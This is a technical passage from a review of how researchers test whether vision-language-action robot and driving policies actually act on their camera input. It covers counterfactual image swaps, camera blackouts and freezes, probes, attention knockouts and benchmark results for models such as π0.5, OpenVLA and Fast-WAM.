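The inputs also differ greatly in size. π0.5 converts each camera image into 256 tokens, the units the model processes, while an instruction takes only about 21, according to Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. A demonstration contains hundreds of different images but usually only one instruction. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, argue that this leads policies to neglect the instruction.

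In one experiment, a policy received 100 simple commands, such as moving up or down, while only the image was changed. With the usual image, it moved in the commanded direction 98 percent of the time. Without an image, this fell to 63 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. With an image from a demonstration of the opposite movement, it fell to 35 percent. The policy clearly used its camera, but mainly to retrieve the movement paired with that picture. An arm could likewise recognise a familiar kitchen and replay the movement it learned there, without checking whether the cup was still in its gripper.

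Fine-tuning on a small dataset with repeated layouts makes this kind of recall more likely. LIBERO's training set has 1,693 demonstrations of 40 tasks but only about 20 different scenes. In two of its four parts, all ten tasks share one scene.

Predicting actions in chunks, which is now standard in models for robot arms according to Kadam and Parsa, can make copying score worse in training. If the policy in the toy example had to predict ten actions from every frame, braking would begin somewhere in 30 of its 100 predictions instead of 3, as long as the car cruises for at least nine frames before it brakes. But a longer chunk also means that the robot moves for longer without new sensor data.

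### Memorised movements

Swann and colleagues looked for memorisation inside the models using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They called a feature general if it switched on briefly at the same kind of event, such as a grasp, in many demonstrations, and memorised if it stayed on through one demonstration or a few similar ones. In the four layers they examined of π0.5's vision-language network, 97 percent of the features were memorised after fine-tuning on LIBERO, and 89 percent after fine-tuning on DROID, a larger collection of real recordings from many places.

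The 97 percent figure is the share of features classified as memorised, not the share of the model's behaviour that is replay. It does not account for how much each feature affects the robot's movement, and one of the few general features responds to grasping and placing in more than 99 percent of the LIBERO demonstrations. A simple classifier sorted the features after learning from only 30 hand-labelled examples per dataset, which excluded ambiguous cases. The researchers acknowledge that it can label a general feature as memorised if the feature responds to a rare event. The lower figure for DROID suggests that varied data help, but the researchers used a different classifier for each dataset, which may explain part of the gap.

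The researchers also altered features while the simulated robot was running. One feature is normally active while the arm carries an object. When they increased it in three tasks, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way. This looks like a false completion, and it shows that an internal signal for carrying can drive the arm when its gripper is empty. But the researchers forced that signal, so the experiment does not show how often a policy produces it by mistake.

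### Training without images on purpose

Some developers deliberately strengthen learned priors. Lin and colleagues cut 9,560 recorded demonstrations into short pieces, such as a lift or a push, and gave each piece its own instruction. After checking the pieces by hand, they kept about 33,000 and removed the images. A model learned to predict the movements from the instructions and body readings alone, before ordinary fine-tuning with images. It succeeded in 82 percent of runs on three real-arm tasks, compared with 48 percent when the pieces kept their images and 38 percent without this extra training.

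They say that the method also makes policies more robust, because it reduces their reliance on visual shortcuts. To test this, they added random noise to the camera images in two of the three tasks. These are the average success rates for those two tasks, with 40 runs behind each figure:

| Pretraining | Clean images | Noisy images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 27.5% | 22.5 |
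| With images | 52.5% | 42.5% | 10 |
| Without images | 90% | 67.5% | 22.5 |
| Both kinds mixed | 82.5% | 70% | 12.5 |

The model pretrained without images did much better under noise than the one pretrained with them, but it also did much better without noise. Noise lowered its success rate by more than twice as many points, although with so few runs that difference could be chance. The results show that it was better at these tasks, but not that noise affected it less. The drop in its success rate does suggest that it still used its camera after fine-tuning.

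Noise is also a poor test of the main risk, which is that a stronger prior makes the policy less responsive to what the camera shows. Noise makes an image harder to read but doesn't move the cup or the buttons, so a policy that ignored its camera would do equally well with and without it. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons was specified in the instruction. A policy that had memorised the buttons' positions could succeed without using the camera, as long as nobody moved the buttons.

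The researchers' test with simple commands has a related limit, because it treats an unchanged movement as the right response to a changed image. That is reasonable for "move upward", but it would be wrong for "put the cup on the shelf" if the new image showed the cup on the table. The researchers say the method isn't meant to replace vision for locating objects.

*Learning Action Priors for Cross-embodiment Robot Manipulation* (Jing, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with less of this risk. The paper compares the part of the model that produces movements to a "blindfolded apprentice" practising basic motions. In early training, one network compresses a recorded movement into a short summary, and another learns to rebuild the movement from it. The second network learns how to carry out a movement but not which one to choose. In later training, the model has to produce the summary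 from images and the instruction, so the camera images can still determine the choice.

However, the model also receives a compressed history of its body readings and actions, the kind of input that led to copying in the earlier experiments. It reportedly trained faster and succeeded more often, especially on real tasks with few demonstrations, where the arm also moved more decisively. Moving decisively helps when the cup is in the gripper, but a success rate does not show whether the arm would turn back if the cup fell.

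## How can a test show that a sensor governs an action?

To find out whether the arm would turn back, a tester can use a matched-pair test, in which two runs differ in only one sensed fact. Here, that fact is whether the cup is in the gripper or on the table. The test needs controls, since the arm's movements can differ for reasons unrelated to the cup, or match because the camera image never showed the difference.

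### The procedure

1. Name one fact and the action it should change, such as a stopped car in the lane and the distance the vehicle plans to travel.
2. Hold every other input fixed, including the instruction, the recent speed and the random numbers the model draws when it generates a plan.
3. Change the fact, and confirm that the new input shows that change and no other.
4. Collect many actions under each condition and measure how far apart the two sets are.
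5. Run one condition again with nothing changed, to find out how much the actions vary by themselves.
6. Change an input known to matter, for comparison.

A simulator makes the second and third steps fairly easy. Cercola and colleagues built pairs of scenes with the same site, rendering and vehicle motion, and removed only the obstacle from one scene in each pair. Real footage takes more work. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to erase one object from recorded camera frames while keeping the car's recorded motion. An erased car can leave a shadow or reflection, so they checked every edit and threw out pairs with traces of the erased object, such as the red glare of a taillight.

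Added objects can look artificial too. Cercola and colleagues first placed a stationary vehicle in a reconstruction of a real drive. They then ran a stricter test in which a car already in the recording drove on in one run and stopped in the other.

The repeat run in step 5 can overturn a result. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) asked general vision-language models to choose a driving action from a simulator image. When they replaced the image with a grey rectangle, one model, Kimi-K3, changed its answer on 77 percent of frames. A standard statistical test showed a strong link between image and action. But the model also changed its answer 79 percent of the time when given the same image twice, so the grey rectangle caused no more changes than the model's own randomness did.

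A finding of no effect also needs a check, because the image may not contain the relevant information. De Curtò and colleagues wrote a simple program that measured the gap to the vehicle ahead from the image alone, with an average error of 9 cm. The images therefore contained enough information, and the models failed for another reason.

Testers also have to choose when to measure. In an open-loop test, the model produces one plan for a fixed scene, and the tester scores that plan. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle carries out its plans, and its movements change what the sensors report next. Once the vehicle brakes in one run but not the other, the two runs also differ in speed and view, so only the first plans can be compared cleanly. The closed-loop test is still needed to show whether a weak first response grows quickly enough to prevent a collision.

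### Action authority in numbers

Cercola and colleagues write action authority as

Δ(e) = D( q(z(o₁, e)), q(z(o₀, e)) )

Here o₁ is what the cameras show with the hazard present, o₀ is what they show without it, and e is the vehicle's recent motion, which is the same in both cases. The model turns these inputs into an internal representation z, from which it generates a distribution q of planned paths. D measures the difference between two distributions.

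In this invented example, a delivery vehicle is moving at 5 m/s and plans four seconds ahead. The tester collects six plans under each condition and records how far each plan would take the vehicle before it stops or the four seconds run out. To calculate D, the tester sorts both lists of distances from shortest to longest, pairs them in order, and averages the six gaps.

| Condition | Planned distances (m) | Difference from first row, D |
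|---|---|---|
| Clear lane | 19, 20, 20, 20, 20, 21 | – |
| Clear lane, repeated | 19, 19, 20, 20, 21, 21 | 0.3 m |
| Stopped car 12 m ahead | 16, 17, 18, 18, 19, 20 | 2.0 m |
| Clear lane, recent speed given as 3 m/s | 11, 12, 12, 12, 12, 13 | 8.0 m |

The stopped car changes the plans six times as much as a repeat run does, so the camera has a real effect on braking. But the effect is too small to keep any of the six plans from running into the car. To stop 2 m short of it, the vehicle would have to cut its planned distance from 20 m to 10 m, which is five times the change the test found.

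The comparison with speed depends on how large a change the tester makes. If the false speed had been 4.5 m/s, its effect would have looked much smaller. Cercola and colleagues therefore call a sensor's authority insufficient only if the plan still hits the obstacle and the sensor's effect is small compared with that of an input known to matter.

Comparing whole distributions reveals effects that an average would hide. If the stopped car made three plans halt at 10 m and three accelerate to 30 m, the average would remain 20 m, but D would be 9.7 m. A large D can also come from bad responses, like the acceleration here, so the tester has to check the direction of the change.

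### Six ways to change the input

Researchers alter sensor inputs in several ways, which support different conclusions.

| Change | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blank the image | The action depends on receiving an ordinary image | The blank image may itself disrupt the model |
| Freeze the image | The action depends on new images arriving | The old image stays nearly correct for a while |
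| Swap in an image from another scene | The action depends on what the image shows | Many facts change at once |
| Add or remove one object | The action depends on that object | Editing can leave traces |
| Vary an object's distance | The response has the right size and starts early enough | It needs many matched scenes |
| Make two sensors disagree | One sensor outweighs the other | The combination may be physically impossible |

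A short test can miss the effect of freezing a camera's image. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, robot arms with a frozen wrist camera moved in almost the same direction as arms with a live one for the first second. Between about two and a half and four seconds after the freeze, the two directions were nearly unrelated. Freezing can also remove evidence of motion. When Cercola and colleagues gave a driving model called VaVAM a single repeated frame instead of a video, its planned paths became too short to reach the obstacle, so the model appeared to avoid it every time.

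Hiding one object from a camera shows more precisely which part of the image matters, and a simulator can do this for one camera at a time without changing the physics. *Blackout vs. Freeze* hid the gripper's fingers from the wrist camera, and π0.5's success rate fell to 25 percent. Hiding the fingers from the camera that views the whole scene made little difference.

Varying the distance to an obstacle shows whether a model responds to that distance or only to the obstacle's presence. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, one of the models that de Curtò and colleagues tested, did respond to distance. The gap ahead was typically 5 m when it chose to stop and typically 27 m when it chose to slow down. However, its steering was not grounded in direction. It chose to steer left in 50 of the original images, but never chose right when those images were flipped left to right.

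In a disagreement test, a robot arm's two cameras show the same cup in different places. The tester first shows the cup at place A in both views, then at place B in both, to confirm that the arm can reach each place. Next, the scene camera shows the cup at A while the other camera shows it at B, and then the tester swaps the two positions. If the arm always goes where the scene camera shows the cup, that camera governs the reach. However, the arm will never have seen one cup in two places at once during training, so its behaviour in this test may not carry over to ordinary use.

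### Why a blank image is hard to interpret

Blanking is the easiest change to make, but its results are ambiguous if the model never received blank images in training. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out part of a photograph pushes image classifiers towards unrelated categories and makes them use the rest of the picture less well. A robot that moves wildly when its image goes black may therefore be responding to the blackness rather than to the loss of information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes deletion, which removes information, from spoofing, which supplies false information. A black image would have the second effect if the model treated it as a picture of a dark room.

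A model can also pass a blanking test without using the content of its images. In experiments by de Curtò and colleagues, MiniCPM-V-4.5 chose to slow down on 142 of 144 real frames and to stop on all 144 blank ones, which by itself would suggest that it depended completely on its camera. But when the researchers swapped in a frame from a different traffic situation, its answer stayed the same 99 percent of the time, so it was responding to the presence of a road picture and hardly at all to what was on the road.

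This ambiguity also matters when blanking is the baseline for measuring other effects. Manalu and colleagues edit a model's written reasoning and report the effect as a percentage of the effect of blanking its cameras. If part of the blanking effect comes from the strangeness of the blank image, that percentage will understate the effect of the edits.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reviews the remedies. Researchers can fill the gap with realistic content, though this may add artefacts. They can retrain the model on images with missing parts, which takes a lot of compute and produces a different model from the one they wanted to test. Or they can design the network to handle missing inputs from the start.

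Blocking a signal may make a network fail simply because something it has always received is missing. Replacing the signal's content with content from another run avoids much of this problem. *EWAM* (2026) applied both tests to its robot model, which predicts future camera frames internally and uses them to generate movements. Blocking access to the predicted frames in the network's middle layers cut success from 93 to 4 percent. Leaving the connection open but inserting predictions from a different, successful run of the same task cut success from 25 out of 25 runs to 4 out of 25.

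In one task, the robot must adjust a bottle, and the correct arm depends on which way the bottle faces. The inserted predictions came from a run in which the robot began with its right arm. In all five runs with these predictions, it again began with its right arm, although three of the bottles needed the left. The content of the predictions therefore affected the choice of arm, since a missing input alone would not explain why the robot copied that particular run.

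Swaps can also reveal that a model does not use an input at all. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested a robot policy with an extra input meant to help it work when cameras are moved. The policy behaved much the same whether this input matched the scene, came from another scene or never changed, so the paper concluded that the input's content probably had no influence.

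### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also examine the network itself with probes, small decoders that test whether a fact is available in it. But a probe can detect a fact that has little effect on behaviour. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene the same and changed the instruction to name a different object within the arm's reach. Probes recovered the newly named object with high accuracy, yet in simulation the four policies tested still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials. The experiment concerns an instruction, but a sensed fact could also be available and unused.

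A probe learns to detect a fact, such as a mug's height, from any useful pattern in the policy's internal representation. The policy learns only to reproduce demonstrated movements, so it may not use that pattern. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) removes the pattern and checks whether the action changes. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) defines a stricter test. In the mug example, the researcher would shift the representation until the probe reads a new height, then compare the resulting actions with those the policy produces when the mug really is at that height. If the actions match, the policy responds to the pattern as it would to the mug's actual height.

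What a probe reads from a model's representation often doesn't match what happens when the representation is shifted along the probe's direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a probe read the current positions of mugs well, but that shifting the representation this way often moved the physical quantity the wrong way.

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, used several methods to study the internals of π0.5 and OpenVLA. They first compared each model's representations before and after robot training. Text representations changed most in π0.5, and visual ones changed more in OpenVLA. The comparison shows which representations training changed, but Shi and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of perception or grounding.

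They then made attention maps. Both models are transformers, networks in which weights set how much each token draws on the others. Averaging the weights between the action tokens and each patch of the image shows where the action part of the model gets its visual information. In OpenVLA, the patch with the highest weight lay on the robot or a relevant object 96 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent in π0.5. An attention map does not show how this information affects the movement. A policy could draw heavily on the patch that shows an empty gripper and still keep moving to the shelf.

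An attention knockout tests whether a sensor governs an action by blocking some of the model's attention connections and then running the robot. Shi and colleagues blocked the action tokens' access to either the images or the text on four sets of LIBERO tasks, with 200 runs each.

| Blocked while generating actions | π0.5 success | OpenVLA success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.5–99.5% | 58–75.5% |
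| Images | 0–4% | 1–44% |
| Text | 39–99% | 0% |

OpenVLA combines the images with the text before it generates an action, so the text tokens already carry visual information. When Shi and colleagues blocked that earlier step, OpenVLA failed every run. The 44 percent therefore doesn't show that the model can do without its camera. If a model still succeeds on some runs after a knockout, the knockout may have missed another route by which sensor data reaches the action.

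They also checked that the collapses were not a side effect of tampering with the network. Blocking the unimportant token that marks a new line lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 0.4 points, while blocking the whole prompt lowered it by 70.5. But a knockout tests only whether a pathway is necessary, and the researchers caution that failures caused this way may not resemble failures in normal use. A knockout also removes the whole picture, so it shows that π0.5 needs its images to work, but not that the model would respond to a cup that had just fallen.

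Hiding particular things in the image can show which of them the robot's actions depend on. Replacing the target object with background lowered π0.5's success by 76 points on average. Hiding the whole robot lowered OpenVLA's success more (69 points) than hiding the target object did (48 points), which suggests that OpenVLA relied heavily on the image of its own arm.

### Robust or indifferent?

Suppose mud on the lens lowers one vehicle's score by 30 points and another's by 5. The second vehicle may be better at recognising things through mud, or it may have made little use of its camera even when the lens was clean. In one of the simulators that de Curtò and colleagues used, a policy that always slowed down, whatever the camera showed, crashed in 3 percent of runs, while a scripted controller with exact knowledge of the traffic crashed in 37.5 percent. The scripted controller was weak, but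 the result shows that a policy can score well while ignoring the camera, in which case mud on the lens would not change its score.

Both readings are possible for the results of Huang and Gao (2026) in *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking*. They trained a VLA model only on clean images to drive a simulated rover across the Moon's surface to a landing module. They compared it with a conventional system that maps hazards and then plans a path. Under dust and optical effects such as lens flare, the VLA model docked more often in five of six conditions. With dust at 50 percent opacity, it touched a hazard in 42 of 100 runs, compared with 65 for the conventional system. With the strongest optical effects, the figures were 33 and 46.

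The learned policy's behavior depended at least partly on its camera images, since it touched hazards in about 10 percent of runs with clean images and much more often with dust. Its advantage over the other system came partly from that system's weaknesses. The other system had to locate printed markers on the landing module before it could dock, and under the strongest optical effects it failed to find them in 50 of its 83 unsuccessful runs. Huang and Gao suggest that pretraining on broad image data may have made their policy less sensitive to dust, but they did not test the effect of pretraining separately from that of the policy's design. They also did not measure how much a given boulder changed the rover's path.

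That measurement would tell the two readings apart. The tester adds a boulder to the rover's route and records how far the planned path moves sideways, first with a clean lens and then with a dusty one. These invented results show three possible outcomes:

| Policy | Shift caused by boulder, clean lens | Shift caused by boulder, dusty lens |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 2.0 m | 1.8 m |
| Indifferent | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
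| Grounded only with a clear view | 2.0 m | 0.2 m |

Dust alone might barely change the path of any of these policies, and all three could score equally well on an empty route. *Beyond Appearance Shifts* (2026) likewise tests policies with harmless edits and edits that change the meaning of the task.

The test is fair only if the boulder is still visible through the dust. Testers could check this by running a separate detector or asking people to find the boulder. If the boulder is completely hidden, no policy can steer around it, and the right response to the dust is to slow down or stop. Huang and Gao propose training their policy to stop when the view is too uncertain.

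It is harder to show that a sensor governs an action when a driving planner also has a memory. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) gave existing planners stored street-level photographs of the next 100 m or so of the route. Heavy mud on the cameras lowered one planner's score on a driving benchmark by 53 percent without the photographs and by 32.5 percent with them. Across five kinds of dirt and damage, the photographs reduced the average loss from 20.6 to 13.9 percent.

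To test whether the planner used the content of the photographs, the researchers replaced them with photographs from 500 m away. The score fell by 7 percent, and attention moved almost entirely from the photographs to a built-in fallback that does not depend on the location. In a version without the fallback, the score fell by 20 percent. The stored photographs therefore influenced the planner, and the fallback limited the damage when they were wrong.

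But these tests measure the influence of the memory, not of the live camera. A stored photograph can show a stop sign hidden by mud on the camera, but not a child who is crossing the road now. The smaller loss under mud could mean that the planner combines old and new information well, or that it relies increasingly on the stored photographs. To find out, a tester could keep the stored photographs the same and add a pedestrian to the live images, with mud light enough to leave the pedestrian visible. If the planner brakes as firmly as it does with clean cameras, the memory has made it more robust. If it brakes less than the same planner without the photographs, the memory has weakened the camera's influence on braking, even though the benchmark score went up.

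## What have such tests found in robot arms?

Li and colleagues came close to running the cup test on a real arm. They trained π0 to pick up a cup and put it in a box, then made the gripper close too early, when it was near the cup but not around it. The arm's body readings suggested a grasp, while its cameras showed there was none. The arm carried on to the box in 46 of 50 trials and went back to the cup in the other four.

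The researchers then replaced the body readings with zeros. This time the arm went back to the cup in 33 of 50 trials and carried on in 17. The 33 returns show that the images held enough information to reveal the miss and that the policy could produce the right movement. When the arm had its body readings, it therefore most likely carried on so often because the images had weak action authority and the readings outweighed them.

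Replacing the arm-position readings with zeros does not solve the problem, because it lowered success in ordinary runs from 70 to 40 percent. Part of that drop may have occurred because the policy treated the zeros as a real arm position. In simulation, the same change had a much smaller effect on π0, lowering its average on LIBERO from 94.2 to 90.5 percent.

The 17 trials in which the arm carried on without body readings need another explanation. A closed gripper beside a cup looks much like one that is about to lift it, so the picture may trigger the same learned movement.

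### A benchmark that a replayed movement cannot pass

Li and colleagues also built a simulated benchmark of eight LIBERO tasks in which repeating a demonstration leads to failure. In five tasks, the simulator forces the gripper open once it has stayed closed for a set time. The object falls at the same point for every model, and the arm gets 30 to 50 extra steps to recover it. Two tasks swap the butter with the cream cheese, and one moves both a bowl and the plate it belongs on.

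Their remedy, ReViP, adds a second vision-language model that looks at the scene once per action chunk. It lists what it sees, for example that the arm is not holding the cream cheese, and describes the current stage of the task. ReViP compresses this model's internal representation into a short list of numbers, which it uses to adjust the policy's own image and instruction tokens P:

P′ = P + α(γP + β)

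Here γ and β come from the second model's output and strengthen some features of the tokens while weakening others. The number α, which the policy learns in training, sets the size of the adjustment. The adjustment does not change the body readings.

| Model | Dropped objects | Swapped objects | Moved objects | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 13% | 0% | 12% | 10% |
| π0 | 38% | 15% | 70% | 36% |
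| π0-Fast, a variant of π0 | 37% | 40% | 84% | 44% |
| ReViP, small second model | 62% | 37% | 84% | 59% |
| ReViP, large second model | 65% | 39% | 88% | 62% |

ReViP gains 26 points over π0 using a second model with 72 billion parameters, but a second model with 3 billion achieves most of that gain. With α fixed at zero, success on dropped objects was 38.6 percent, about the same as for plain π0, so the improvement comes from the adjustment. The small version takes 62 milliseconds per prediction instead of 45. On the real arm, ReViP recovered from a dropped cup in eight of ten runs and from a dropped toy in seven, compared with four and three for π0.

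These scores count finished tasks, not false completions. An arm that goes back for the dropped butter but fails to grasp it scores the same as one that never goes back. π0 finished 78 percent of runs after dropping the cream cheese but only 24 percent after dropping the butter, although both are small blocks. A policy that always ignored drops would have failed with both, so the difficulty of the second grasp probably explains some of the failures.

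ReViP also uses a separate model to detect the drop. That may be good engineering, but it doesn't show that the policy's own camera input gained influence over the movement. Li and colleagues did not repeat the early-closing test with ReViP, which would have been the most direct check.

### When a camera goes black or freezes

*Blackout vs. Freeze* examines what happens when a camera fails and the policy has to rely on its remaining inputs, whereas in the early-closing test the cameras worked and the policy mostly failed to act on them. The experiments used π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a newer version of GR00T, each trained once with body readings and once without. Each policy received images from a scene camera, which views the whole workspace, and a wrist camera. The experimenters made one camera fail by either turning its image black or repeating the image from the moment of the fault.

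These are the success rates for the policies with body readings when the fault lasted the whole run. Each rate comes from 450 runs across three of LIBERO's four parts.

| Camera fault | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Scene camera black | 28.9% | 51.6% |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| Scene camera frozen | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 3.6% | 0.0% |

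The experimenters measured contacts, forces and joint speeds only on Spatial, one part of LIBERO, with 150 runs per condition. They found the following for π0.5 with body readings and a wrist-camera fault from the start.

| Measure, Spatial tasks only | No fault | Black | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Time steps touching something other than the target | 2.0% | 1.4% | 19.5% |
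| Runs that moved another object by over 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Runs with a force above 100 N for five steps in a row | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| Runs in which a joint exceeded its speed limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

A black camera image and a frozen one both make the arm fail its task, but a frozen image makes the arm much more dangerous to anything nearby. GR00T showed the same pattern. A joint exceeded its speed limit in 3 percent of runs with a black wrist image and in 82 percent with a frozen one.

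After the wrist image freezes, the arm's movements match normal ones at first and diverge later. In the first second, the cosine between the directions of the frozen-image and normal movements was at least 0.99 for both policies, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds after the fault, it was −0.10 for π0.5 and 0.07 for GR00T. With a black wrist image, the cosine for π0.5 over the same period was still 0.74.

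A plausible reason is that the old picture is accurate at first. If it shows the gripper 10 cm from a bowl, moving towards the bowl is correct. But the picture still shows that gap after the arm has arrived, so the policy may keep commanding the same movement. A conventional controller with a stuck sensor can run away in the same way. An operator who watched only the first second would see nothing wrong, but a separate check on the images could detect the repetition almost at once.

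The timing of a camera failure also matters. When the scene camera went black only after the gripper had closed, π0.5 still finished 66 percent of the Spatial runs. When the image instead froze at that point, π0.5 finished 7 percent, so an old view of the scene was much worse for this policy than no view.

Body readings misled the arm in the early-closing test, but they helped these arms keep hold of an object they could no longer see from the wrist. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4 percent of Spatial runs with body readings and 29 percent without them. GR00T dropped it in 7 percent with them and 43 percent without. Freezing the wrist camera caused fewer drops than blacking it out, but with body readings the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

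### Training for a broken camera

One remedy is to include the fault in training. The experimenters retrained π0.5 with one camera's image blacked out in a fifth of the training examples. On the Spatial tasks with body readings, training with a black scene camera raised success under that fault from 22 to 94 percent. It also raised success under a frozen scene camera from 3 to 53 percent, averaged over two training runs. It did not help when the wrist camera failed.

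Training a robot arm with wrist-camera blackouts can increase both its success rate and its unwanted contact. The contact figures here cover roughly the first five seconds of each run.

| π0.5 with a black wrist camera, Spatial tasks | Success | Time steps with unwanted contact |
|---|---|---|
| With body readings, ordinary training | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| With body readings, blackout training | 74.7% | 2.2% |
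| Without body readings, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Without body readings, blackout training | 56.0% | 3.5% |

An arm that hesitates touches very little, so some of this increase is harmless. With body readings, the retrained arm touched other things no more often than an arm with two working cameras, which did so in 2.5 percent of steps. Without body readings, contact rose above the normal level of 2.3 percent, which the success rate alone would not show.

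A second remedy, which needs no retraining, replaces the network's representation of a failed camera's image with the average representation of many normal images. With a black scene camera, this raised π0.5's success on the Spatial tasks from 23 to 65 percent, but the share of runs in which the arm disturbed another object rose from 7 to 13 percent. When the wrist camera went black around the moment of the grasp, the replacement lowered success from 77 to 51 percent. The average representation contains no current information, and the experimenters suggest that the policy may act on it as if it were a valid view.

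The experimenters also looked for the part of the network that blackout training had changed. Copying only the vision-language backbone from the retrained policy into the original one raised success with the scene camera blacked out from 23 to 90 percent. Copying only the part that outputs movements raised it to 26 percent. Success barely rose when they adjusted the original policy's attention weights to match the retrained policy's split between cameras and body readings. This is another reason not to treat attention as a measure of influence.

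### Evidence that arms depend on their cameras

Other experiments show that these policies use vision more than the early-closing test might suggest. *DERAIL* (2026) altered one input at a time for five policies on all four parts of LIBERO, with 2,000 runs per policy and condition. Two of the policies, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, are world-action models, which learn to predict video as well as movements. The normal success rates below come from the models' own papers or releases.

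| Policy | Normal | Body readings frozen at the start | Instruction replaced by "remain still" | One flat colour in place of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 86.6% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 41.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 7.9% | 19.3% | 1.7% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | – | 58.7% | 0.1% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | – | 55.6% | 1.9% |

Without real images, every policy failed almost completely, and most of the few successes were accidents. For example, when the task was to switch on the stove, π0 and π0.5 sometimes did so by drifting towards it while turning the gripper and bumping the knob.

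A flat colour has the same weakness as a blank image. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Velocity Steering for World Action Models*, avoided this weakness by giving Fast-WAM ordinary video from an unrelated training episode, which played forward as the robot moved. The instruction and body readings stayed correct. Success fell from 92 percent to 2 percent or less on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark of two-armed tasks, and to zero on every part of LIBERO. With the correct images and an instruction from a different task, Fast-WAM still completed 25 to 31 percent of RoboTwin runs.

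So Fast-WAM's movements depend on what its images show. But its failure when shown the wrong scene doesn't prove that it would respond to a dropped cup, because a policy that only recognised familiar scenes and replayed the usual movements would fail too.

*Blackout vs. Freeze* also reports a finer test, in which the two cameras disagreed. The experimenters shifted the target object by 3 cm in one camera's image and recorded the movement the policy predicted, without carrying it out. They compared the resulting change in the predicted movement with the change when both images showed the shift. When π0.5's gripper was within 6 cm of the object, a shift in the wrist image alone typically produced 87 percent of that change, and a shift in the scene image alone produced 3 percent. At 24 to 40 cm, the figures were 61 and 38 percent.

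π0.5's reach was therefore grounded in the object's position, mostly through the wrist camera. The experimenters kept only the half of the cases in which the shift changed the movement most, so the percentages show how the cameras share control and not how reliably the policy responds. Removing the objects from the wrist image had a matching effect. With body readings, π0.5 then finished 3 percent of the Spatial runs and GR00T none, although the scene camera still showed every object.

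An experiment in *DERAIL* suggests how an arm can depend so heavily on its cameras and still carry an empty gripper to a box. OpenVLA-OFT had already begun to reach for a bowl when the experimenters changed its instruction to "remain still". It picked up the bowl anyway in all 20 trials. When they erased everything from the images except the robot and the bowl, it still picked up the bowl in 17. It never picked up the bowl when they froze both cameras at their first images, or when they hid the robot from the scene camera and froze the wrist camera.

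A camera image of the gripper close to a bowl was enough to make the policy continue the grasp. Camera images can therefore trigger a learned habit, as body readings can, because the policy responds to the part of the image that usually comes before a grasp. This could explain the 17 trials in which π0 carried on to the box without body readings. It also means that giving the camera more weight would not by itself make an arm respond to the detail that matters, such as whether the fingers are around the cup.

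### Following the scene and neglecting the instruction

In these experiments, policies ignored the instruction more often than the camera. The policies that Jiang and colleagues tested in simulation nearly always went for the usual object when told to fetch another one, and two of them did the same on real arms. Across six real scenes, π0.5 reached for the original object in 81 percent of trials and for the newly named one in 11 percent. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94 and 4 percent. Explicit training does not easily fix this. *DERAIL* tested OpenVLA-OFT after training it on 100 examples of standing still. When the policy was told to stand still in the middle of other tasks, its gripper travelled an average of 41 cm over the next 100 steps.

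The instruction does have some influence, depending on how much the scene reveals about the task. In the part of LIBERO called Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so the scene cannot show which task to do. There, the instruction "remain still" cut the five *DERAIL* policies' success to between 2 and 13 percent. In the other parts, the scene often identifies the task, and success stayed as high as 96 percent. Wording can matter even when the meaning stays the same. Zhan and colleagues found that Fast-WAM succeeded with 81 percent of the easiest reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus and 46 percent of the hardest. Scenes that allow several tasks are better for testing sensors, because in other scenes a correct movement may just be the usual one.

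### What new layouts add

π0.5's success fell from 96.9 to 25.7 percent when objects were moved to new positions. The image-replacement results rule out the explanation that the policy repeats a fixed movement regardless of what its cameras show, because it fails without its usual images. It may be using the images only to recognise the scene, or it may be unable to complete an unfamiliar reach.

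Success in a new layout is easier to interpret than failure. When Li and colleagues moved both the bowl and its plate, the π0 policy still finished 70 percent of runs. It could hardly have done so without using its cameras to find them, since repeating the demonstrated movement would have missed. When they swapped the butter and the cream cheese, which have similar packages, π0 finished only 15 percent. A policy that uses its cameras to locate objects therefore can't be assumed to tell them apart.

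What the testers randomise also matters. RoboTwin's harder setting varies the clutter, lighting, background, table height and wording of the instruction. Fast-WAM scored 92.2 percent in the plain setting and 91.9 percent in the harder one. Except for the table height, these changes should leave the required movement much the same, so the result shows only that Fast-WAM performs about as well when irrelevant details change.

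### From simulation to real arms

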